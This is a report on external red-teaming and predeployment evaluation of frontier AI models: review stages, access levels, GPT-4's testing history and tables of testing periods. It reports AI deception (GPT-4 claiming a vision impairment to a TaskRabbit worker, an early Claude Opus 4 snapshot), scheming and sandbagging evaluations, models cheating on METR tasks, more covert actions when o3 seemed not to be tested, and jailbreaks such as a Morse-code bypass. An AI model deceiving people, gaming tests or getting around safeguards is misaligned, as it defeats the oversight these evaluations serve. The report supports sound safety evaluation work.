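# Time, money and compute for external red teams: what a thorough review of a frontier AI model needs and how long reviews have lasted

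## What an outside review of an AI model consists of

An external evaluation is a test of an AI model by people outside the company that built it. Most such tests concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Before releasing a new one, a developer checks it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for bad conduct, such as deceiving the people it works for. Several developers also let external evaluators test the model before release, which is called predeployment evaluation. These evaluators may be companies, non-profits or government institutes. Some act as a red team, deliberately trying to make the model fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses before others do.

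Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three related models and gives OpenAI's assessment of how dangerous each could be in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Evaluators often publish their own reports too.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, outside testers can check or repeat a developer's own tests, study the same question with different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. In each case the most serious error is a false negative, in which the review misses a dangerous capability or behaviour. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that more time and deeper access would make false negatives rarer, and notes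 that evaluators tend to get days rather than weeks.

### The main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures how much a model can do on its own. METR worries mainly about AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and about AI that can acquire computers and money, keep them, and evade shutdown. Its best-known measurement rests on about 170 software tasks, most of which human contractors have also done against the clock. Those times are a human baseline, a measurement of how skilled people do on the same task. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each task length and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model of November 2025, this "time horizon" came to 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost six hours. METR takes no payment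 for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free tokens. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word; developers measure and price the use of their models in tokens.)

Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. It puts models into staged situations and records whether they falsify data, switch off oversight or deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology and the strength of the safeguards around it. Its question sets range from general biology to practical troubleshooting involving biological agents that could be made into weapons.

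Two government institutes cover a wider range. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, describes its programme in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The programme covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse, models acting autonomously, effects on society, and the models' safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 on cyber, software and AI-development tasks before its release. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown both institutes how some of their safeguards work, so that the institutes could look for weaknesses.

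### The stages of a review

A review begins with a contract. The developer wants to protect its trade secrets, and the evaluator wants to protect its test questions, because if they leak into training data, the next model may score well from memory. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat the two needs as one problem. SecureBio keeps some of its questions entirely to itself, reports only summary scores so that developers cannot tune a model to particular items, and forbids them to train on any part of its tests. It asks some companies to cover its costs but never accepts money that depends on the result. A standard set of terms speeds up this stage, while extra testers and computers do not. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that developers appoint one person to handle the evaluator's requests. The parties can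 settle all of this before the model is ready.

Much of the test design can happen early too. AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments before it uses the model, and drafts the report with the results left blank. It leaves the final prompts, tool set-ups and settings until later, because it can only tune those on the model. An evaluator with a year's notice could therefore arrive with excellent tests and still need days to make them work on an unfamiliar model.

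The developer gives evaluators access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training. The model usually stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator's software exchanges text with it over an interface. Evaluators prefer to have at least two versions. One should be as close as possible to the planned release. The other, which developers call "helpful-only" or "railfree", lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, because evaluators learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to discuss a virus. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for both kinds. The version tested can differ from the one released. Apollo Research found more strategic deception in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 than in any model it had studied before. Evaluators can't get a checkpoint sooner by adding staff. AISI has considered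 doing most of its testing on a similar model that is available earlier, but calls it an open question how similar the two would have to be.

The evaluator then connects the checkpoint to its test software. Many tests need a scaffold, a program around the model that lets it run commands, open files and see the results. AISI built a free framework for this, Inspect, which Apollo Research adopted in 2024. New models can still cause unexpected problems. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had to use an interface that could not return several candidate answers to one request. Its scaffold therefore used more tokens for each action, and METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest up to then. More engineers help a little with such problems, but good documentation from the developer probably helps more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI gave METR a set-up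 guide written for outside assessors (METR, 2026).

Elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance, is harder to speed up. The evaluator tries different prompts, settings and tools, gets around safeguards, and sometimes trains the model further. It should do this on different tasks from the ones it will score, or the score will be too high. The scaffold alone can make a large difference. METR estimated a time horizon below one hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, against 2 hours 42 minutes on METR's scaffold, although the two sets of tasks were not quite the same. An evaluator who had tried only the developer's scaffold would have badly underrated the model. A larger team can try several set-ups at once, but each round of tuning builds on the results of the last, so elicitation takes some calendar time whatever the budget. It also has no natural end,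 and AISI does not claim to get close to the best performance a determined user could reach.

Extra compute saves the most time during the automated runs. The attempts do not depend on one another, so an evaluator can run hundreds at once if the developer allows that much traffic. The steps within each attempt still have to run in order, so running more attempts at once does not shorten a long one. AISI estimates that its lightest, fully automated set of tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting.

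Expert probing takes many hours of human work. A chemist or a security specialist either works through the steps of a set scenario with the model or starts from a broad goal (AISI's example is "make a lot of money") and sees how far the model gets. Adding experts shortens the work if the evaluator can find them, but the Frontier Model Forum describes people who combine testing skill with deep knowledge of a field as scarce. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model, need recruits, careful design and time for the participants to do the work. AISI plans to begin the intensive human work only when the quick tests turn up something worrying or unexpected. This saves effort on models that raise no concerns, but it leaves the slowest work until the end of the review period for the models that matter most.

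Someone also has to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had another model screen 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and METR's staff judged that 14 of those were real cheating. Scoring the 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate depended far more on how METR scored cheating. It was 11.3 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three robust. More readers shorten this stage, and automated screening shortens it further, since the screening model had caught 95% of known cheats in an earlier sample, but compute cannot settle what should count as cheating.

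Reading also reveals faults in the tests. METR found seven tasks that were broken or unclear, and leaving them out raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 3 hours 28 minutes. Rerunning the affected tests mostly takes compute. If the fault is in the checkpoint, the evaluator has to wait to hear from the developer and then repeat any work the fault affected.

Reviewers can write their report faster if they already have a draft, but they may need answers that only the developer can give. On 5 November 2025, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether anything in training had suppressed the model's abilities or taught it to hide its reasoning. OpenAI answered the most critical ones five days later. METR could not verify the answers and assumed they were true.

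In the last stage, the developer checks the report for confidential material. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Under an informal understanding, the team checked only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. SecureBio lets developers point out business secrets but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings. The length of this stage depends on the developer's reviewers, and the evaluator has to leave time for it before the release date.

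### Access window and testing time

The access window is the calendar time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the end of that access or the model's release. Testing time is the part of the window in which the evaluator worked on the model. Published accounts often include only one of the two, and the difference can be large.

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is unusually detailed. OpenAI gave METR access to an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and to another on 7 November. On 11 November it told METR that the second was the final one. On 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, and the system card followed on 18 November. METR had access for about two weeks, but it collected nearly all of its published results after the warning, which left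 two days before it sent the preliminary report. Before then, it had studied failed runs by the early checkpoint to find out which of its tasks were broken.

Reviewers may have some kinds of access for only part of a review. Apollo Research had three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and could see the model's written reasoning on only two of them.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

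Evaluators classify access by how much of the model it exposes, and Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. Black-box access lets the evaluator send the model text and read its output, sometimes including its written reasoning, but not see its inner workings. Grey-box access adds a partial view of those workings, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and may let the evaluator train the model further on its own data. White-box access gives full access to the system, including the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and gradients (which show how changing its parameters would alter the result).

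Deeper access can answer questions that black-box testing leaves open. The reasoning of many recent models includes remarks that they seem to be in a test, and they may behave better for that reason. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited such remarks out of the reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

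White-box access also takes longer to use. An evaluator who retrains a model has to assemble the data, train the model and then rerun the tests. Reading activations means building tools for that particular model and checking that they measure what they should. Outsiders start at a disadvantage because, as Apollo Research concedes, developers know far more about their own training runs than a third party could feasibly learn. The developer may also have to set up an isolated environment first. Charnock and colleagues therefore pair white-box access with a review period longer than the 20 business days that a European code of practice treats as adequate for most evaluations.

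The one partial exception is access to token probabilities, which lets an evaluator read off how likely a short answer is instead of asking repeatedly and counting, as a black-box tester must. If the model gives an answer 1% of the time, estimating that rate by repeated asking with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 10,000 tries. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer who cannot offer more time could partly make up for it with this kind of access. Since September 2026, Apollo Research has argued for replacing the short window with evaluators embedded at the developer, who would have the same access as employees and follow a model through its development instead of waiting for the final checkpoint.

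## The six months before GPT-4's release

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Press reports about short reviews of newer models often compare them with the six months before that release. That figure comes from OpenAI and refers to its own safety work. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvement of the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) reports "more than 6 months" of work across the company after training ended, and an OpenAI product page describes six months spent making the model "safer and more aligned".

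OpenAI does not claim in any of these that an outside group tested GPT-4 for six months. Outside experts could probe the model during part of that time, and most seem to have spent a working week or less on it. The team that later became METR also had access, but only to earlier versions, and OpenAI's system card does not give the length of that access.

### From the end of training to release

The dates below come from the system card, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), from OpenAI's later statement and from one of the outside testers, Nathan Labenz, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*

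| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4, starts work on its release plan and begins recruiting outside experts. Labenz gets access as a business customer and then joins the red team. |
| End of October 2022 | Labenz has tested the model for about two months. Late in the project, testers receive a version that should refuse dangerous requests. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5. |
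| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI runs its own adversarial tests on the launch version. |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4. |
| 5 April 2023 | OpenAI publishes its statement about "more than 6 months" of safety work. |

"Six months" is approximate. Early August to 14 March is a little over seven months, and OpenAI had begun some of the work even earlier, including safety tests of earlier checkpoints.

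The model kept changing during these months, and OpenAI describes two versions in the system card. GPT-4-early could follow instructions but had few safeguards, while GPT-4-launch had further training to make it more helpful and less harmful. For that training, OpenAI used examples that included prompts from the red team. It also used GPT-4 as a grader, which rewarded the model for refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4-launch was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI therefore spent much of the six months fixing the model. An outside review that only finds and reports faults could be shorter, although someone would still have to check the fixes.

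OpenAI also waited six months partly because, according to the system card, it feared that launching GPT-4 would speed up a race between developers and lower safety standards. Forecasters recruited by OpenAI predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months would reduce this risk. Because concerns about competition partly determined the length of the period, it is a poor measure of how much testing GPT-4 needed.

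### The outside experts

More than 50 outside experts took part. OpenAI lists their main fields as fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. It chose these fields partly because earlier models had shown risks in them and partly because users were taking an interest in them. OpenAI thanks 41 testers by name in the card. It concedes that the group leaned towards people with advanced degrees or industry experience and with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably affected what they looked for.

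The best evidence on how much the testers worked comes from *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of them. It reported that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of those interviewed received about $100 an hour. If the range of hours holds for all 50 testers, the group worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, or roughly three months to a year of full-time work for one person.

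Labenz, whom Murgia also interviewed, was far above that range. He says he worked 80 hours a week for two months, unpaid and almost entirely alone. That is roughly 700 hours, more than the low estimate for all 50 experts combined.

Labenz thought poorly of the project. By his account, there were only about 30 participants, half of them barely engaged, and most had little skill at writing prompts. He said they repeatedly underestimated GPT-4 because their prompts kept it from reasoning step by step. OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback and told them nothing about when it planned to launch. If he is right about the prompts, some of the group's testing missed capabilities GPT-4 had, and more time would not have helped without better elicitation.

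This is one person's view, and Labenz had fallen out with the project. OpenAI removed him from the red team after he took his concerns to a member of its board. Many of the other testers who spoke to Murgia considered the assessment rigorous. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who was also on the red team, was closer to Labenz's position. He argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that this kind of testing had to go further.

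Labenz's count of 30 participants and OpenAI's count of 50 may differ because people joined at different times. OpenAI approached Paul Röttger, a specialist in online hate speech, in the autumn of 2022, according to the technology news site Sifted. An expert who joined then had less time with the model than one who joined in August, so the outside experts did not all have access for the same period.

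Röttger tried to get harmful text out of the model, such as a recruitment message for a terrorist group, reported what he got, and tried again after OpenAI had worked on the problem. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses of AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw the answers in her area become considerably safer over the months. Testers can see such changes only if they still have access after the developer has finished a round of repairs. A tester with ten hours can therefore learn more by spreading them over four months than by using them all in one week.

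A longer window also gives testers time to connect the model to other tools. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent, and that with added tools, including scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it had found somewhere to have the compound made. The system card describes a similar set-up, in which a tester connected the model to a literature search, a chemical database, a supplier's catalogue and a program for planning syntheses. That system started from a leukaemia drug and found related compounds for sale. Yet the card also reports that red teamers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances. White's account is hard to reconcile with that, unless the card refers only to tests without such tools.

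### What ARC Evals could test

OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Its staff built a simple scaffold that let the model delegate work to copies of itself, and investigated whether this system, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

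The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding traces of activity. In one test, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

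ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own, but it could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task) and did not have the final version before release. The final version could take in more text at once and, in some cases OpenAI had observed, was better at solving problems. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 after more than six months of safety work, it wrote in the system card that ARC still had to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge these abilities reliably.

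That December, ARC Evals published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each of them 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to carry out a complete phishing attack on a real student, who had agreed to take part. Human overseers intercepted the emails, and when a model refused a step, they rewrote the refusal so the run could continue. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. The best agent completed four tasks, all easy.

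Kinniment and colleagues chose 12 tasks that they thought were easier than surviving and spreading in the real world. If they were right, a system capable of that should complete most or all of the tasks, so an agent that fails most of them is probably far from capable of it. This argument is weaker for the underlying models, because the study tested only four particular combinations of model and scaffold, built with moderate effort. It also ran each agent only once per task, so chance could have affected the results considerably. Kinniment and colleagues say explicitly that fine-tuning or better scaffolding could produce more dangerous agents from the same models.

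Kinniment and colleagues also compared the early version of GPT-4 with the released one. The released version completed a few more tasks on nearly the same scaffold. They suggest that OpenAI's later fine-tuning may have caused the improvement, even though it was not aimed at these abilities. The released version could also handle much longer prompts, so the comparison does not isolate one cause. Whatever the cause, the system ARC examined before the launch was weaker than the one the public received, which made a false negative more likely. More weeks with the early version would not have fixed this.

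The 2023 study met only one of the two conditions in the system card. It covered the released version, but ARC still had not fine-tuned the model.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) said the time had fallen from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this reckless and thought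 OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that a person with knowledge of GPT-4's testing said the tests revealed dangerous capabilities only after two months. The same person accused OpenAI of "just not prioritising public safety at all".

OpenAI disputed the conclusion that its testing had become careless. Asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. The spokesperson called OpenAI's safety practices "really rigorous" and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not very fair, but gave no testing periods that would contradict the newspaper's.

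Windows Central reported that testers got "up to" six months with GPT-4, which fits the evidence from 2022 better than a flat six months does. Röttger joined in the autumn, and Labenz's testing ended after about two months. The article also groups OpenAI's staff with outside testers, although staff had the model throughout and could test the launch version, while outsiders worked on earlier versions. It would be fairer to compare the days an outside group had with a newer model to the weeks or months a similar group had with GPT-4. ARC is the most obvious candidate, but OpenAI's system card doesn't give the length of its access. Several experts did keep access for months, so the contrast between months and days probably still holds, but the ratio is uncertain.

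The discovery after two months is harder to interpret, because it is unclear which capabilities the person meant. Those capabilities may have taken weeks of exploration to find, in which case a review lasting a few days would have missed them. But the right expert may have joined only around then, as OpenAI was still recruiting in the autumn, or the tester may have done very little by that point. Someone who spends 20 hours on a model over four months has done about 10 hours' work after two. In either of the last two cases, a team of experts who were ready on the first day might have made the same discovery within a week.

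Some of GPT-4's abilities were obvious almost at once. Labenz wrote within hours of first using it that he was turning to it instead of search. An ability that depends on special tools, like White's chemistry system, would take longer to discover. The report of a late discovery is therefore a reason to worry that very short reviews will miss abilities, particularly those that depend on special tools, but it doesn't establish a minimum length for a review.

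The testing of GPT-4 doesn't show that a thorough review needs six months. To show that, someone would have had to give a second team the same model for a week and compare what the two teams found, and nobody reported doing so. Testers in 2022 were also working out their methods as they went (Kinniment and colleagues call their tasks a pilot), whereas later evaluators could start with tests already built.

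The GPT-4 case also cannot show that six months is enough. OpenAI left customised versions and image abilities out of the system card's scope, and it called the red teaming useful but not a comprehensive evaluation. It also published examples of prompts that still got around the launch version's safeguards. Some faults could only appear later. A revised copy of the card describes cases in which GPT-4 refused a request for an image in English but accepted the same request in Morse code and passed it to DALL-E 3. OpenAI had not released that image generator when GPT-4 launched. Heather Frase, a red-team member at Georgetown University, told Murgia that systems behave differently once people are really using them.

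During his two months on the red team, Labenz wrote a prompt that got GPT-4 to carry out spear-phishing, in which an attacker deceives a chosen person with messages tailored to them. He says the prompt kept working on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023, and that a subtler prompt worked even then. OpenAI had months to deal with this before the release, and Labenz believes it could have done so at modest cost but chose other priorities.

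## How long outside testers have had with later models

For models after GPT-4, developers and evaluators have disclosed testing periods ranging from three days to about ten weeks. Of the sixteen periods with a stated length, ten lasted eight days or less. Most of the disclosed periods appear in system cards or evaluators' reports. The fullest collection is Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which covers the period up to April 2026.

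Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked and corrected the result, and asks readers who need verified figures to consult the originals. Three of Chen's entries match the originals. OpenAI says in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* that METR worked on those two models for 15 days. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max begins on 4 November 2025, and SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Other entries could still be wrong, and any row below that names only Chen relies on Chen's quotations.

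OpenAI and METR gave different figures for the same work on o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's was 15 days, and METR's was "only three weeks", according to Chen. The figures may agree, since three five-day weeks contain 15 working days, but if OpenAI meant calendar days, METR's is about six days longer.

The access window and the testing time often differ, so the table has a column for each. A dash means the source gives no figure. AISI is the British institute, and CAISI is the American one.

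| Model and release | Outside tester | Access window | Testing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | – | Chen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Recruited red teamers | About 2.5 months before release (Chen's inference) | – | Chen |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days | – | Chen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – | Chen |
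| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly one week | Chen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | Chen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI; Chen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Up to 4 weeks | 3 weeks | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | – | Chen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 2 days for most published results | METR |
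| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | – | 8 days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | – | 3 working days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | – | Chen |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | – | SecureBio |
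| GPT-5.6, preview 26 June, general release 9 July 2026 | Four private red-team organisations | 23 days to preview, 36 to general release | More than a month | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, as above | METR, SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, AISI | – | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | – | Apollo Research |

AISI and SecureBio also tested GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't give the length of either test, though it mentions that AISI had "a limited amount of testing time".

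The table leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Their developers may have disclosed testing periods, so their absence is not evidence of how long outside testers had. METR lists an outside evaluation of Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026 and done in partnership with the developer.

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet row may not belong in a record of predeployment testing. Anthropic released that model in February 2025 and METR dates its report 4 April, so METR could have done some or all of the week's work after the release.

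### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release followed 13 days later, on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

OpenAI staggered the release because the US government asked it to, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. They cited security concerns while the administration was building a framework for testing new models. According to the article, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its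 launch.

OpenAI announced that it would keep testing during the preview and had told the government which partners were taking part. It added that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, unlike that of Anthropic, whose Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had also come under US restrictions. Fortune also mentioned an order from earlier that month on voluntary early government access for up to 30 days.

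The preview gave at least some evaluators more time. According to OpenAI, four private red-team organisations had access from 3 June and tested for more than a month. The preview began 23 days after they got access, on 26 June, so their testing must have continued for at least a week into it. If OpenAI had released the model to everyone that day, these organisations would have had about three weeks with it before the public got access.

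These organisations were looking for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI gave them a version of the model that behaved like the product. Unlike a real attacker, they could also read the reasoning of the system that screens the model's answers and see at once how it had classified each attempt. OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak worked on several examples and then tried it on longer hacking tasks. It changed the safeguards as the reports came in, and says it had dealt with all the findings from the four organisations before the launch.

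AISI tested the same safeguards in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and trying again after OpenAI changed the system. In every round up to the launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. In this kind of test, an evaluator can establish in an afternoon that a weakness exists, but repairing it and checking the repair takes weeks, so the length of the review depends heavily on how fast the developer works.

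Other evaluators benefited less from the preview. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 26 June, the day the preview began, so the evaluation it describes did not benefit from the extra 13 days. SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research may have used them, but OpenAI gives no dates for their work. OpenAI published an updated system card at the general release on 9 July, as it had planned from the start, but did not state which outside results were new.

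The companies in the preview were users of the model, and OpenAI called them trusted partners. Everyday use can reveal faults that a test misses, but a company doing its own work has little reason to look for ways to misuse the model. The same applies to the nearly 200 early-access partners that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), gave feedback on that model before its release. The table includes neither group.

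OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages that September. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

### Medians by year

The calculation below counts each table row with a usable number once. It uses the length of the evaluation where the source gives one and the access window otherwise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it uses the two weeks METR gives for the whole evaluation. AISI and Apollo Research together count once for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Chen's source gives a single figure for both. The four organisations that tested GPT-5.6 also count once as a group.

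| Year | Periods in days, shortest first | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6, 12, about 70 | 12 | 6 to about 70 |
| 2025 | under 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 14, 15, 21 | 7.5 | under 7 to 21 |
| 2026, to September | 3, 3, 7, 8, 36 | 7 | 3 to 36 |

The 2025 median is 7.5, halfway between 7 and 8, the fourth and fifth of that year's eight figures. For 2024 and 2026, the median is the middle figure.

The 2025 median barely depends on the doubtful entries. It stays the same if o3 counts as 21 days instead of 15, or if GPT-5 counts as the 28 days between METR's first access and the release. It becomes 8 days if Claude 3.7 Sonnet is left out, or if the list includes a two-week test of GPT-5's resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), which Chen mentions without quoting a source for its length. Microsoft's red team spent "several weeks" on GPT-5 with more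 than 70 experts, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, and Chen does not treat it as an independent tester.

Two of the three figures behind the 2024 median come from METR's work on one launch, that of o1-mini and o1-preview. Counting them as a single 12-day evaluation would leave two figures, with a median of 41 days. The median excludes Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups had for an unspecified "number of weeks". Including it would raise the median slightly.

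The median for 2026 depends on how one counts the four organisations. Counting each separately raises it from 7 days to 22, because four of the eight figures are then 36. Counting GPT-5.6 only up to its preview shortens the longest period to 23 days and leaves the median at 7. The calculation omits Apollo Research's time with Claude Opus 4.6 because Chen gives only an upper limit. Including it would put the median between 5 and 7.5 days, depending on the true figure.

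The yearly figures also combine OpenAI's models, which have a median of 13 days over the whole period, with Anthropic's, which have a median of 7. Separating the two developers makes 2026 look worse than the combined figures do, with OpenAI's median falling from 14.5 days in 2025 to 8 in 2026 and Anthropic's from 7 to 5. But the 2026 medians are based on three testing periods for OpenAI and two for Anthropic, so one more disclosure could reverse either change.

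### A drop in 2024, then ups and downs

Testing periods have not shrunk steadily since GPT-4. For the twelve launches from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, the longest testing periods in the table were, in order, 12, 7, 7, 15, 21, under 7, 14, 8, 7, 8, 36 and 3 days. When each launch is compared with every later one, the later model had the shorter period in 33 of the 66 pairs and the longer one in 29, with four ties, which is close to what chance would produce.

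Including GPT-4o, which outside testers had for ten weeks, adds twelve pairs, and the later model had less time in all of them. Testing time therefore fell between May and September 2024, and the table shows no clear further fall from o1 onwards.

Following one evaluator over time is a better test of whether review periods have shrunk than pooling all evaluators, because a single evaluator's methods and staffing change less. METR's time with OpenAI's models did not decline steadily. It had 12 days for o1-mini and 6 for o1-preview in September 2024, 7 days for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at least 15 for o3 in April, three weeks for GPT-5 in the summer and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, then 8 days with Opus 4.5 and 3 working days with Opus 4.6, but three reviews are too few to establish a steady decline.

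The drop in 2024 is hard to measure because the kind of tester also changed. Individual experts whom OpenAI recruited to probe the models had the long periods with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. METR, which had more of the later periods than any other tester, runs prepared tests, and its predecessor's time with GPT-4 is unknown. The four organisations that tested GPT-5.6 are the closest match to the GPT-4o red teamers. They had about five weeks, compared with ten for GPT-4o, so time for this kind of red-teaming roughly halved. Comparing GPT-4o's ten weeks with METR's 6 days on o1-preview would instead suggest a twelvefold cut.

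Even ten weeks may overstate how long testers had with GPT-4o before launch. That figure runs from the start of red-teaming in early March to the launch, and OpenAI did not state how long any one person had access. Red-teaming continued until late June, about six weeks after the public got the model.

### Periods that nobody has disclosed

Chen warns that the disclosed periods may not be typical, since many outside evaluations have no published length. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI names five outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, the cybersecurity company Pattern Labs, and the American and British institutes. It gives a length only for METR's work. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI gives access dates for four unnamed organisations but not for the five evaluators it names, including Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities.

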